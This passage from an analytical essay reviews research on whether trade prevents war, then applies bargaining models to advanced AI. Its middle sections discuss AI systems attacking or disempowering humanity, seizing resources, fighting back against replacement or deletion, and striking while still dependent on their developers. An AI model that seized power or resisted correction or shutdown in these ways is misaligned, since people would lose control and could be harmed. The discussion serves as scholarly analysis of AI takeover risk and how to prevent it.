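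The result also depends on which pairs of countries are studied. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) applied their critics' methods to data on all pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992 and found no relationship between trade and peace. The relationship appeared when they kept only neighbours and pairs with a major power, which have most of the disputes. Thousands of the other pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, barely trade but have nothing to fight over, so including them makes trade and peace look unrelated.

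The strongest early evidence against the idea that trade promotes peace came from Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996), which covered 1870 to 1938. Its 14,341 yearly observations included 270 disputes and 14 wars. Disputes were less common when countries had low to moderate trade dependence, but more common when dependence was extensive. Trade had no detectable effect on whether countries went to war, but with 14 wars, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

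Barbieri also measured trade differently, by each partner's share of a country's total trade. Suppose one country's foreign trade equals 4 percent of its income, and half of that trade is with a single neighbour. Another country's foreign trade equals its whole income, and a tenth of it is with the same neighbour. By Barbieri's measure, the first country is five times as dependent on the neighbour as the second (50 percent of trade against 10). By Oneal and Russett's measure, the second country is five times as dependent as the first (10 percent of income against 2). Oneal and Russett's measure fits the bargaining model better, because it shows how much of its income a country would lose if that trade stopped.

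Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* shifted attention away from trade in goods. It found that economic development, open capital markets and similar foreign-policy interests all went with fewer disputes. It also found that democracy no longer explained the peace between democracies once a statistical test included these factors. Rich countries with open markets tend to trade a lot, so in a study that measures only trade, the effects of wealth or finance may look like effects of trade.

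### Does trade cause peace, or peace cause trade?

Merchants avoid places where they expect fighting, and governments restrict trade with enemies. A study could therefore find that trading partners rarely fight even if trade had no effect on war. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) finds that both armed conflict and hostility over trade greatly reduce trade, while routine diplomatic quarrels have no effect. It estimates that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

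To separate cause from effect, Oneal and Russett tested whether past trade helps to predict disputes once past disputes are taken into account. Using data on nearly 10,000 pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992, they concluded that it does. Their earlier work on the same period had found that a dispute was 43 percent less likely between two countries that both depended on their trade with each other than between a typical pair, while a dispute reduced trade by only 8 percent. Such a small drop suggests that the link doesn't come only from disputes disrupting trade, but it also raises doubt that leaders avoid disputes for fear of losing trade. Actual wars presumably disrupt trade far more.

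Two other studies estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other, and found that conflict reduces trade but trade doesn't reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, reanalysed the data from both studies and traced this result to how the studies had handled distance and size. One had left distance out when explaining disputes, which can hide a peaceful effect of trade because neighbours both trade more and quarrel more than distant countries. The other had not adequately allowed for the size of countries. After correcting both problems, Hegre and colleagues found that trade does reduce conflict.

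The best recent test uses changes in trade that politics didn't cause. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1962 to 2014, when air freight became much cheaper. Christopher Meissner, one of the four researchers, explains the method with Philip Luck in *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an essay for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is about 14,000 kilometres and the air route is less than 3,000, so cheap air freight brought the two countries much closer together. It made little difference to Germany and Norway, which already had a short sea route. If trade prevents conflict, the risk should have fallen most for pairs like Lithuania and Iraq.

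Doubling the trade between two countries reduced the yearly chance of a militarized conflict between them by roughly 30 percent. Higher trade also made governments less likely to see each other as rivals. The opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, had a similar effect.

This is much better evidence than a correlation, but cheap flights also brought tourists, migrants and foreign managers. If those contacts made countries less hostile, the estimated effect of trade would include their effect too.

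### Trade with one rival and trade with everyone else

The effect of trade between two countries on their risk of war also depends on their trade with the rest of the world. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, use a bargaining model in which each government knows its own prospects in war better than its rival does. Trade between the two countries raises the cost of fighting and makes a settlement more likely. Trade with the rest of the world makes them less dependent on each other, which lowers the cost of fighting. They tested this on conflicts from 1950 to 2000, and also found that a conflict raised the cost of trade between the two countries involved but did not significantly raise the cost of their trade with others.

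The effects were largest for pairs of countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, which have the most to quarrel about. The table shows the average risk of a military conflict for such a pair in 2000, and Martin and colleagues' estimate of the risk if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

| | Overall trade as in 1970 | Overall trade as in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade with each other as in 1970** | 3.67% | 4.81% |
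| **Trade with each other as in 2000** | 3.41% | 4.46% |

Growth in direct trade lowered the risk for these neighbours, but growth in overall trade raised it by more, so globalization as a whole raised it by about a fifth. Martin and colleagues think globalization also made a worldwide war less likely, because countries that trade with everyone would lose a great deal in such a war.

The Cato Institute's *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?*, a summary of research by Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun, reports that openness to world trade promotes peace, especially between distant countries. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because in Martin and colleagues' main estimates openness raises the risk of conflict only for countries less than about 3,000 kilometres apart and lowers it for those farther apart.

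A country's trading partners may also defend it. In Jackson and Nei's model, trade gives countries a reason to keep allies they would otherwise drop, and more to lose by attacking an ally. In their historical data, countries that traded heavily with their allies were less likely to be at war with anyone.

Most of the evidence now suggests that direct trade reduces conflict, at least between the pairs of countries most likely to quarrel, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Martin and colleagues estimate that the 154 percent growth in direct trade between the median pair of near neighbours from 1970 to 2000 cut the risk of conflict by only about 7 percent. Feng and colleagues found a much larger effect, a 30 percent reduction for each doubling of trade. The effect of overall trade remains contested. Nearly all these results concern disputes in general. Martin and colleagues' estimates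 are in the same direction when they count only conflicts with more than 1,000 military deaths, but wars between great powers are too rare for this kind of statistical analysis.

### Trade as a threat

A state can threaten to cut off trade with a partner that depends on it. Suppose the trade in the running example is worth 0.05 to A but 0.15 to B. A could demand nearly 0.15 to keep trading, and would lose only 0.05 if it stopped. A could also gain more by threatening war, because B would now concede up to 0.85 to avoid it.

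Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called a modern version of this "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. Payments, internet traffic and supply chains run through a few hubs, and a government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange payments abroad, disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from Europe and the United States. This hurt Iran's trade even with countries that had no quarrel with it. China has similarly used its position in the supply of rare earths, tightening export licences since 2023.

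Such measures can replace a war if the target gives in. But a country that expects to be cut off is in the position Copeland considers dangerous, and each use of a hub gives other countries a reason to expect the same treatment. The milder response is to depend less on rivals, which many governments now call "de-risking".

In *The Fragmentation Paradox*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) apply a bargaining model to the United States and China. The side that would lose more from war makes a concession to keep the peace, so each side has a reason to understate its losses, and talks sometimes fail. They estimate that in the mid-1990s China was making concessions worth 0.2 percent of American consumption. As the United States came to rely on Chinese goods, the concessions shrank, and by 2015 they had disappeared.

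American tariffs would restore some of that bargaining power, but they would also make war more likely. In the running example, when trade is worth 0.15 to B, A can safely demand 0.85, and it risks demanding everything only if it thinks the chance that B's cost of war is high exceeds about 73 percent. If B cuts its dependence to 0.05, A can safely demand only 0.75, but it will now risk demanding everything if it thinks that chance exceeds 55 percent. If the chance is 60 percent, B's cut replaces peace on bad terms with a 40 percent chance of war.

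Mayer and colleagues calculate that the best American tariff on Chinese goods would be 13 percent if war were not a concern, and 8 percent once they include the risk of war. The 13 percent tariff would be right only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully fell below 60 percent. The calculation uses a model fitted to trade data and is based on a conventional war that damages both sides alike. A nuclear war would do so much more damage that the lost trade would hardly matter.

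### 1914 and 2022

In 1914 Britain was Germany's largest export market, and leading London bankers urged their government to stay out of the war. The two countries fought anyway, even though losing the trade was expensive. Reduced trade might help explain why the war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, since Austria-Hungary had bought most of Serbia's exports until a tariff war that started in 1906 drove Serbia to find other customers. But Germany and Russia traded heavily, and they were at war four days after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

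Copeland argues that German leaders feared losing future access to markets and raw materials. That could explain why heavy trade didn't restrain them, but this fear is hard to separate from their fear of Russia's growing army, which would have pushed them towards a preventive war even if they had expected trade to flourish. The case rules out Angell's belief that economic ties make a great-power war too costly to start. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because war can still break out when trade lowers the risk by 30 percent.

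Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a different test, because Russia depended much more on trade with Europe than on trade with Ukraine. Russia bought about a quarter of Ukraine's exports in 2012, but after it first attacked Ukraine in 2014, that share fell to about a twentieth by 2021. Losing trade with Ukraine was therefore a small deterrent. Meanwhile, the European Union got about 45 percent of its imported gas from Russia.

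Trade with bystanders deters an attacker only if the attacker expects them to cut off that trade. If Russia's trade with Europe was worth 0.2 and Russia saw a one in four chance of losing it, the expected loss was only 0.05. Europe's need for gas gave Russia reason to think the chance was low, so the trade that should have restrained Russia may also have encouraged it. The response was harsher than in 2014. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, and Europe stopped buying most Russian oil, though India and China bought much of it instead. Russia kept fighting. Losses that a government has already suffered no longer deter it, and sanctions can give it a new reason to make peace only if it believes that ending the war would end the sanctions.

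## Whether AI actors would need one another's trade

Trade restrains an attacker only if losing it would hurt the attacker. Countries buy from one another because each makes some things more cheaply than others can, and a modern conqueror has usually needed the conquered people to keep working. Advanced AI could change both conditions, because AI workers might do whatever a rival's people do and run the rival's mines and factories once those people were gone.

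### Trading with someone you could rob

Economists use comparative advantage to explain why a party that is better at everything still gains from trade. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 needed to make the hamburgers, and the AI uses 10 instead of the 20 needed to make the video. Both gain, even though the AI is far better at both tasks, because the AI would have to give up four hamburgers to make a video and the person gives up only one.

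This example compares trading with leaving the other party alone, but the AI might also be able to take the person's energy. It could make 500 videos with those 10,000 joules, while the trade saves it 10 joules, so trade protects the person only if taking the energy would use more than 9,990 joules. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the general point that nobody has to pay those they can force, or whose resources they can take. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their upkeep cost more than their work was worth. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960.

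Suppose a weaker party, sure to lose a war, holds resources that a stronger party could turn into 10 units of value. The stronger party would gain 0.5 units by trading, or 7 by seizing the resources, after losing 3 in the seizure. Trade would protect the weaker party only if the gain from trade plus the losses from seizure exceeded 10 units, and here they total 3.5.

Seizure would still waste 3 units and end the trade, so both sides can do better with a settlement. If the weaker party hands over 6.5 units, the stronger one also gains 0.5 from trade, which gives it as much as it would get by force. The weaker party keeps 3.5, about a third of what it had. The deal can last without enforcement as long as seizing the remainder would still waste 3 units.

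However, giving up resources may make it easier for the stronger party to seize the rest. Suppose the stronger party loses resources equal to 30 percent of whatever it seizes. Once the weaker party has only 3.5 left, the stronger party would lose only 1.05 by taking the rest, so it can demand more. It stops when the weaker party has about 0.7 left, because seizing that would bring it only about 0.5, no more than it gains from trade. Without the trade, the weaker party would end up with nothing.

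In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky doubts that superintelligent AIs would leave people even a sliver of sunlight. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that share by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault doesn't send that to strangers. A reply in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* points to Paul Christiano's view that superintelligences might care about people a little. A little would be enough, since an AI willing to give up a billionth of the Sun's light for human survival would be giving up more than twice what Earth receives. But people would then depend on the AI's kindness, not on trade.

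### What a superhuman AI would be short of

An AI might still hire people for work it could do itself if doing that work would use up something it badly needed elsewhere. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, first circulated in 2024) gives the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do them in an hour.

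An AI that can copy itself is unlikely to be short of time. It may be short of chips, in which case it could pay people to look after its servers, since people don't need AI chips to live. If it is short of energy, it competes with people for something they can't live without. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would do best to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They think a more capable AI might build fusion reactors and then be short only of chips. But making more chips takes energy, land and materials, so an AI that could expand chip production would soon want more of all three.

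Chip scarcity also determines the most that people could earn. Suppose an hour on one chip does the work of ten human hours. If that chip-hour is worth $500 in its best use, the AI would pay up to $50 for an hour of human work. If chips become so plentiful that a chip-hour is worth $2, it would pay no more than 20 cents. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* concludes that if AIs could replace people perfectly at lower cost, human comparative advantage would exist only in theory, because the resources that keep a person alive would produce more labour if used to run AIs. Another replies that perfect replacement is a very big "if".

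Economic research on growth gives the second commenter some support. When one part of an economy becomes far more productive, spending can shift towards the other parts, which economists call the Baumol effect. Suppose people spend $100 on manufactured goods and $100 on nursing, and want the same amount of each whatever the price. If AI makes the goods a hundred times cheaper, nursing rises from half of all spending to 99 percent. Salib and Goldstein note that farming and manufacturing shrank as shares of the economy this way during the twentieth century. They also cite Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who report a consensus among economists that machines and workers still complement each other. But that evidence comes from machines that each did a few tasks, and the Baumol effect favours people only while some valued work remains that AIs can't do.

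Two AIs might have less to offer each other than an AI and a person do. If one is better at designing drugs, the other may be able to copy or learn the skill and stop needing its designs. They would still own different things, so an AI with chips and an AI with power stations could both gain by trading, but each could also gain by taking what the other has.

### A game between humanity and one AI

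Salib and Goldstein ask how the law could make trade worth more than fighting. They consider AIs whose goals partly conflict with people's, and which are too strong for people to control easily but not strong enough to be sure of winning a war. People and AIs choose at the same time whether to attack, which means trying to disempower the other side permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans don't attack |
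|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI doesn't attack** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000. Salib and Goldstein trace these incentives partly to the law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The company benefits from the replacement, but everyone bears the risk that the old AI fights back.

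Several remedies fail in this model. Threatening to punish an AI that misbehaves adds little, since it already expects deletion. A contract not to attack is useless because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Protection from deletion can work with the numbers above. People could keep the AI working for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI would then do better than by attacking, and people would do better than by leaving it alone. But if a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to divide, and couldn't give the AI more than 1,000 while keeping more than 3,000 themselves. People would also give up something every day to protect the AI, so it would doubt that they meant to continue.

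Small bargains could help, because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time. Today's law gets in the way, since the buyer can take the vaccine and withhold the computing time, and the AI can't sue. The AI's owner can also confiscate its earnings, forbid the deal, or delete the AI. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the right to make contracts, own property, and sue over deliberate harm. Property rights would let AIs keep what they earn, and the right to sue would stop others from dictating terms by threatening to destroy them. Companies already have such rights.

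In their model, each honoured bargain is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 bargains each side has 5,001, more than it could get by attacking. They cite evidence of a similar effect within societies. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But in neither case could one group have replaced the other with machines.

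### Objections to the game

The figure of 1,667 assumes that a gain in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would simply require more rounds, but that is true only up to a point. If each round is worth 0.06 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of bargains adds up to only 5,000. This allows for a discount of about 20 percent a year if the sides bargain daily, but less than 1 percent if they bargain monthly. Peace therefore depends on how much the two sides trade in a year compared with what an attacker could seize.

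The model also assumes that an attacker loses whatever it has already earned. In the three-round version in the article's appendix, each bargain adds 4 to each side's total, and a successful attack leaves the attacker with a total of 10, less than the 12 it would get from three bargains. If an attacker kept the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18. Each side would foresee this and attack earlier. The main game avoids this problem because it has no fixed last round. But an AI that expects people to have nothing to sell in ten years would know roughly when the last round will be.

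Even when trade is worth more than attack, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other will attack makes attacking the better choice. If trade is worth 10,000, the chance must exceed five in six. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to threaten anyone, since giving up the power to exploit them would be a costly signal that people meant to cooperate.

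*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models people choosing between trusting an AI and striking it pre-emptively. If the AI's incentives later change so that it expects at least as much from confrontation as from peace, conflict becomes the only equilibrium. Giving AIs rights could make that change happen sooner, because an AI that earns money can buy chips or influence. Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal would increase the danger if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become so strong that it neither feared people nor needed them.

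They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as bans on investing in weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. They argue that fines can deter an AI only once it has property to lose. They would also deny AIs any general right to privacy or to copy themselves. They suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if people were losing a war, which might hurt an AI far more than it would hurt the survivors. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the fear that AI rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. It finds that existing law, which already balances rights against one another and requires fair procedures, would still allow a shutdown. However, an AI's contracts are worth less to it if it is easier to shut down.

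In an online discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. If they don't, they could sell their land bit by bit and end up in about the same position as the weaker party after it hands over 6.5 of its 10 units, even though no one had threatened them.

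Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player and all people as another. *Against Coercion* (2026), which also defends property rights for AIs, predicts that several AIs from different countries would check one another. Suppose there are five, each expects 4,000 from trading with people, and any of them could get 5,000 by destroying humanity. A lone AI would attack, but with five, the other four would lose 16,000 between them and so have strong reason to stop the attacker. This check works only if more AIs mean more trade. If the five share a total of 4,000, each gets 800, and the attacker could pay the other four 800 each to stand aside and still keep 1,800.

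Humanity is also made up of many players, and an AI usually depends most on the company that built it, for chips, engineers and legal cover. While that dependence lasts, attacking the company might be worth 1,500 to the AI, compared with 3,000 for peace. Once the AI can run on other people's machines, the attack might be worth 5,000 again. The best time to strike a bargain with an AI may therefore be while it still needs its developer.

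### Would automated countries still buy from each other?

States armed with AI would still be made up of people, but automation could remove much of their reason to trade with one another. Suppose a country can make a shirt at home for $10 or import one for $6 from a country where wages are lower. If robots cut the cost to $5 in both places, importing saves nothing. Any country with enough chips and electricity could also use AI to copy the skills it now buys from abroad.

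Even with robots, countries would still have different minerals, and large-scale production would still have advantages. The Baumol effect could also work between countries. As most goods became cheap, the few that only some countries could supply would account for more of the value of trade. An automated country might import far fewer kinds of goods but depend more heavily on the ones it still imported. It could replace foreign shirts by making its own, but if it lost its supply of chips, its automated workforce would stop growing.

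Self-sufficiency might also take a long time. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change an economy. Meanwhile, a country that wanted to automate would need to import machines and materials, possibly from the rival it was trying to stop depending on.

### Would conquest pay again?

In the running example, A's war value fell from 0.5 to 0.2 when it could use only half of what it conquered. If machines let it use nine tenths, its war value would be 0.44. B would still concede up to 0.7, so the bargaining range would shrink from 0.5 to 0.26. A settlement would still be possible, but B would have to concede more to get one, and there would be less room for misjudgement.

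Fast growth weakens the economic case for conquest. Suppose a country could raise its output by a fifth by conquering its neighbour. At 3 percent growth a year, peaceful investment would take a little over six years to achieve the same increase, so a short war might look attractive. If AI doubled output every year, investment would take about three months. Few wars are that quick, and fighting one would divert machines from growth.

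Whether an AI power would gain from conquest depends largely on what limits its growth. If the limit is how fast factories can build more factories, conquest diverts effort from building them. If it is land for solar panels, or a metal found mainly in a neighbour's mountains, investment at home can't replace conquest. The gain also depends on the kind of wealth being seized, because a defender can wipe the AI models in a data centre and wreck the chips before the enemy arrives, but can't destroy an ore deposit. Automation may therefore make skilled, high-technology countries poor targets and put resource-rich countries with weak armies in more danger.

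### Taiwan's chips

Advanced chips are the clearest example of a good that automated countries would still have to trade. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips, and it depends on designs from American firms and on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Both the United States and China would suffer if a war over Taiwan stopped production. An invader wouldn't get working plants, because they need foreign parts and engineers who could refuse to work.

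The chip supply discourages each side from war only to the extent that side can get the chips. In the running example, if a war would destroy a chip supply worth 0.3 to each side, on top of the usual cost of 0.1, A's war value falls to 0.2. If B has stopped most sales of advanced chips to A, A would lose only 0.05 from the destruction of the chip supply. A's war value is then 0.45, and B has to offer more than twice as much to keep the peace. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and has changed the rules several times. The restrictions may slow China's progress in AI, but they also reduce what China would lose if the factories stopped.

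Chips could make Taiwan a flashpoint in another way. If chips replace workers in an automated economy, a country that can't get them will expect to fall further behind each year, like the declining side in the two-period example. It couldn't capture a working factory, but it might gain by denying chips to its rival. This danger should fall as production spreads. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and China is building up its own industry. But as each side came to depend less on Taiwan, it would also lose less in a war there.

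China restricts some AI exports too. In 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including algorithms that recommend content to users, to its list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. China or any other country could apply similar controls to its most advanced models. It might require a licence to install a model overseas but still let foreigners use it through websites and apps.

Whether trade in AI discourages war depends partly on whether the seller hands over a model or only sells access to it. A country with its own copy of a model can keep using it during a war, but one that rents AI labour over the internet can lose it within minutes and can't stockpile it as it could oil. Renting would therefore give the buyer a strong reason to avoid war with the seller. The seller would have less reason to avoid it, because it would lose only the fees and could shut down part of its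 rival's economy on the first day.

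## The decline of great-power war and whether it would carry over

Trade is only one proposed explanation for the long peace among the great powers since 1945. That peace supports the optimists' case about AI powers only if it was more than luck and its causes would still work once the rivals have advanced AI.

### Fewer wars, but larger ones

A great power is roughly a state that can defend itself against any other and whose interests reach well beyond its own region. Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System* lists the wars of such states since the late fifteenth century. Over those five hundred years, wars between great powers became rarer but more serious in every respect except length. Koehrsen's *Has Global Violence Declined* plots the share of years in which great powers fought each other, for each 25-year block. They fought every year in at least one block, but the share had fallen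 to zero by 2000.

War can become rarer and still kill more people. Ten wars that each kill a million soldiers kill fewer in total than one war like the Second World War, in which about 16.6 million died in battle.

The start of the great-power peace depends on which states count as great powers. Levy's list, which Joshua Goldstein reprints, includes China from 1949. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so by that list the peace has lasted 73 years as of 2026, not the 81 years since 1945.

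Annual deaths in war also fell, from around half a million in some of the years just after 1945 to 22,139 in 2007 (Our World in Data, 2016).

### The figures for 2025 and the war with Iran

Since then, deaths from organised violence have risen again. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) estimates that there were about 244,600 in 2025, eleven times the 2007 figure. That is about 3 deaths for every 100,000 people, compared with about 20 in the worst years just after 1945.

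States took part in 65 conflicts in 2025, and eight of these were between states, up from two in 2023. Both totals are the highest since 1946. The count includes any conflict that causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year, so the eight include a border clash between Thailand and Cambodia as well as the war in Ukraine, where at least 94,700 people died in 2025. The past five years produced more battle deaths than the twenty years before them (Rustad 2026, *Conflict Trends*).

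None of the eight set two great powers directly against each other. Russia invaded a country without nuclear weapons, and the United States and its allies sent Ukraine weapons but did not send their armies. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 fits the same pattern, since Iran had no nuclear weapons either. But it spread fast, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists nine countries as involved by 3 March. By then two missiles had flown towards British bases on Cyprus, and Qatar had halted energy production. Each new country brings in more allies and foreign bases, which is one way great powers could end up fighting each other without planning to.

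The long peace has survived in the narrow sense that great powers have not fought each other directly, but it has done little to protect Ukraine or Iran from war. Peace among the strongest AI powers might also do little to protect everyone else.

### Luck or trend?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the long peace its name in 1986. The political scientist John Mueller argued that people had gradually come to see war as a stupid way to settle disputes. Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), described the peace as part of a decline in almost every kind of violence. Gat thinks the decline of war began long before 1945, and points out that the nineteenth century had two long great-power peaces, the second of which lasted 43 years, until 1914.

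A simple calculation shows why others are unconvinced. Suppose great-power wars start at random, with a 2 percent chance each year, or two per century on average. The chance of 80 years without one is then 0.98 to the 80th power, or about 20 percent, which is too high to rule out luck. The result also depends heavily on the assumed rate. The chance is 45 percent at one war per century and only 4 percent at four.

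A sceptic could add that long gaps between wars are bound to occur eventually by chance. If ten wars come at an average rate of two per century, there is about an 89 percent chance that at least one of the ten gaps after them lasts at least 80 years. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the current gap began when nuclear weapons arrived, and people had reason to expect a change then. However, many of them, including Bertrand Russell, expected a change for the worse.

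*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since the first century, each with more than 3,000 casualties. A few enormous wars account for so many of the deaths that the average death toll in the record is misleading. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average is at least one and a half times as high. Wars that killed more than 5 million people came about 93 years apart on average. If such wars come at random, 42 percent of the gaps between them would last 80 years or more. Cirillo repeated the point in *Forecasting* (2020), writing that "a relative peace of a few decades means nothing statistically".

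Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, describes a test he first published in 2018, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He kept each war's starting date but gave it a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. He did this many times to create invented histories in which the chance of a large war never changes. He defined large wars as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the deadliest quarter. Five such wars began from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939. But 62 percent of the invented histories also contained a 64-year period at least that quiet. In these histories, a war as deadly as the Second World War has a 43 percent chance of occurring in any given century.

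Clauset also calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before chance became an unlikely explanation for it (University of Colorado Boulder, *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII*, 2018). Even having no large wars at all after 2003 would shorten that wait by only a few decades. Evidence about rare events builds up slowly, so the long wait doesn't show that the risk of war is unchanged. In an interview with Nautilus, *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset called himself an optimist and said that a model that included who was fighting, where and why might shorten the wait.

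Clauset's test covers all wars between states. The great powers could have stopped fighting one another while other countries fought more, and the total would look much the same. He raises this possibility himself.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same set of 95 wars. They searched for the most likely date of a change instead of testing 1945 alone, and modelled wars of every size instead of only the largest. The most likely date was 1950, though 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War would also fit. Nygård told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that wars after the Korean War killed a quarter as many people as wars before it. An earlier analysis by Hjort and Cunen, described in *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* (Røsjø, 2018), used only the 51 largest wars and pointed to 1965. Mathematicians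 at the University of York also found a change around 1950, and a further shift towards peace in the early 1990s.

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, object to the data that both camps used. For the nineteenth century, it includes only wars between parties that Britain or France recognised as states, so it lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913. This makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful and hides any later decline. The source they use instead lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. About 1.34 began each year up to 1950, and at that rate about 82 would have begun from 1951 to 2011. Only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be less than 1 in 10,000.

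Spagat and colleagues have less evidence about larger wars. Of the wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers, ten began in the 151 years up to 1950 and four in the 61 years afterwards, which is almost exactly the same rate. These wars became rarer only relative to the world's population, which grew enormously. With so few cases, Spagat and colleagues would probably miss even a real decline. Their data also stop in 2011. They calculated that four new wars in the top quarter by size over the next 20 years would undo one of their results, and thought that the war in Ukraine was almost surely the first.

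In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller measured how often pairs of states that could plausibly fight used force against each other. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the world wars. Conflict was therefore common, and either luck or some restraint kept the superpowers' own quarrels small.

We can weigh these two possibilities by starting with even odds between them. On the first view, the yearly risk of a great-power war is still 2 percent. On the second, it fell to 0.2 percent after 1945. Eighty years without such a war have a 20 percent chance on the first view and an 85 percent chance on the second, so the record should shift the odds to about four to one in favour of a real decline. Even then, the chance of a great-power war in the next hundred years is about 31 percent, and more than half of that comes from the one-in-five chance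 that the risk never fell.

### Would the causes still work?

The statistics can't show what caused the decline in war because they can't establish when it began. A start around 1945 or 1950 would fit an explanation based on nuclear weapons, while a start in 1965 would fit one based on public revulsion at the Vietnam War.

Nuclear weapons have the strongest claim to explaining the decline of great-power war. Industry and trade also supported the peace after 1871, but there were no nuclear weapons then, and that peace ended in a world war. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought in 1999 and again in 2025, and both times they stopped early. This restraint should last among states with advanced AI unless AI can find the weapons or shoot them down. AI companies have no nuclear weapons, so they would depend on a government to deter attacks on them.

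An autonomous AI would be hard to deter by threatening to destroy its data centres. They would stand in human countries, so a government might have to bomb its own territory to carry out the threat. The AI might also accept losing nearly all of them, since it could rebuild from one surviving copy. An AI that still relied on people for chips and electricity would be easier to deter.

Aversion to casualties looks weaker as an explanation. Hjort suggests that television pictures from Vietnam made it harder for the United States and its allies to start wars. But NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* reports the Uppsala researchers' estimate that 77,700 people died on the Russian side in 2025 alone. That is more than the roughly 58,000 Americans who died in the whole Vietnam War, yet Russia kept fighting. Casualties seem to restrain a government mainly when its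 public can punish it for them. Robot armies would remove much of that pressure, and an autonomous AI that lost a thousand copies of itself in battle would lose only the machines they ran on.

Democracy explains even less of the long peace. Democracies almost never fight one another, but the Soviet Union and China were not democracies. Democratic AI powers would show the same restraint toward one another if they stayed democratic. They might not, because a ruler who doesn't need people as soldiers or workers has less reason to listen to them. Autonomous AIs have no voters, but a group of them might get some of the same benefit if it needed wide agreement before attacking. Trade would restrain AI powers only as long as they needed what others sold.

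Changed ideas about war may matter more than any of these. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow concluded from data on wars since 1648 that great and rising powers rarely fought mainly for security or material gain. They fought far more often for standing, meaning rank and respect among other states. War no longer brings much respect, so Lebow expects wars among such powers to become much rarer.

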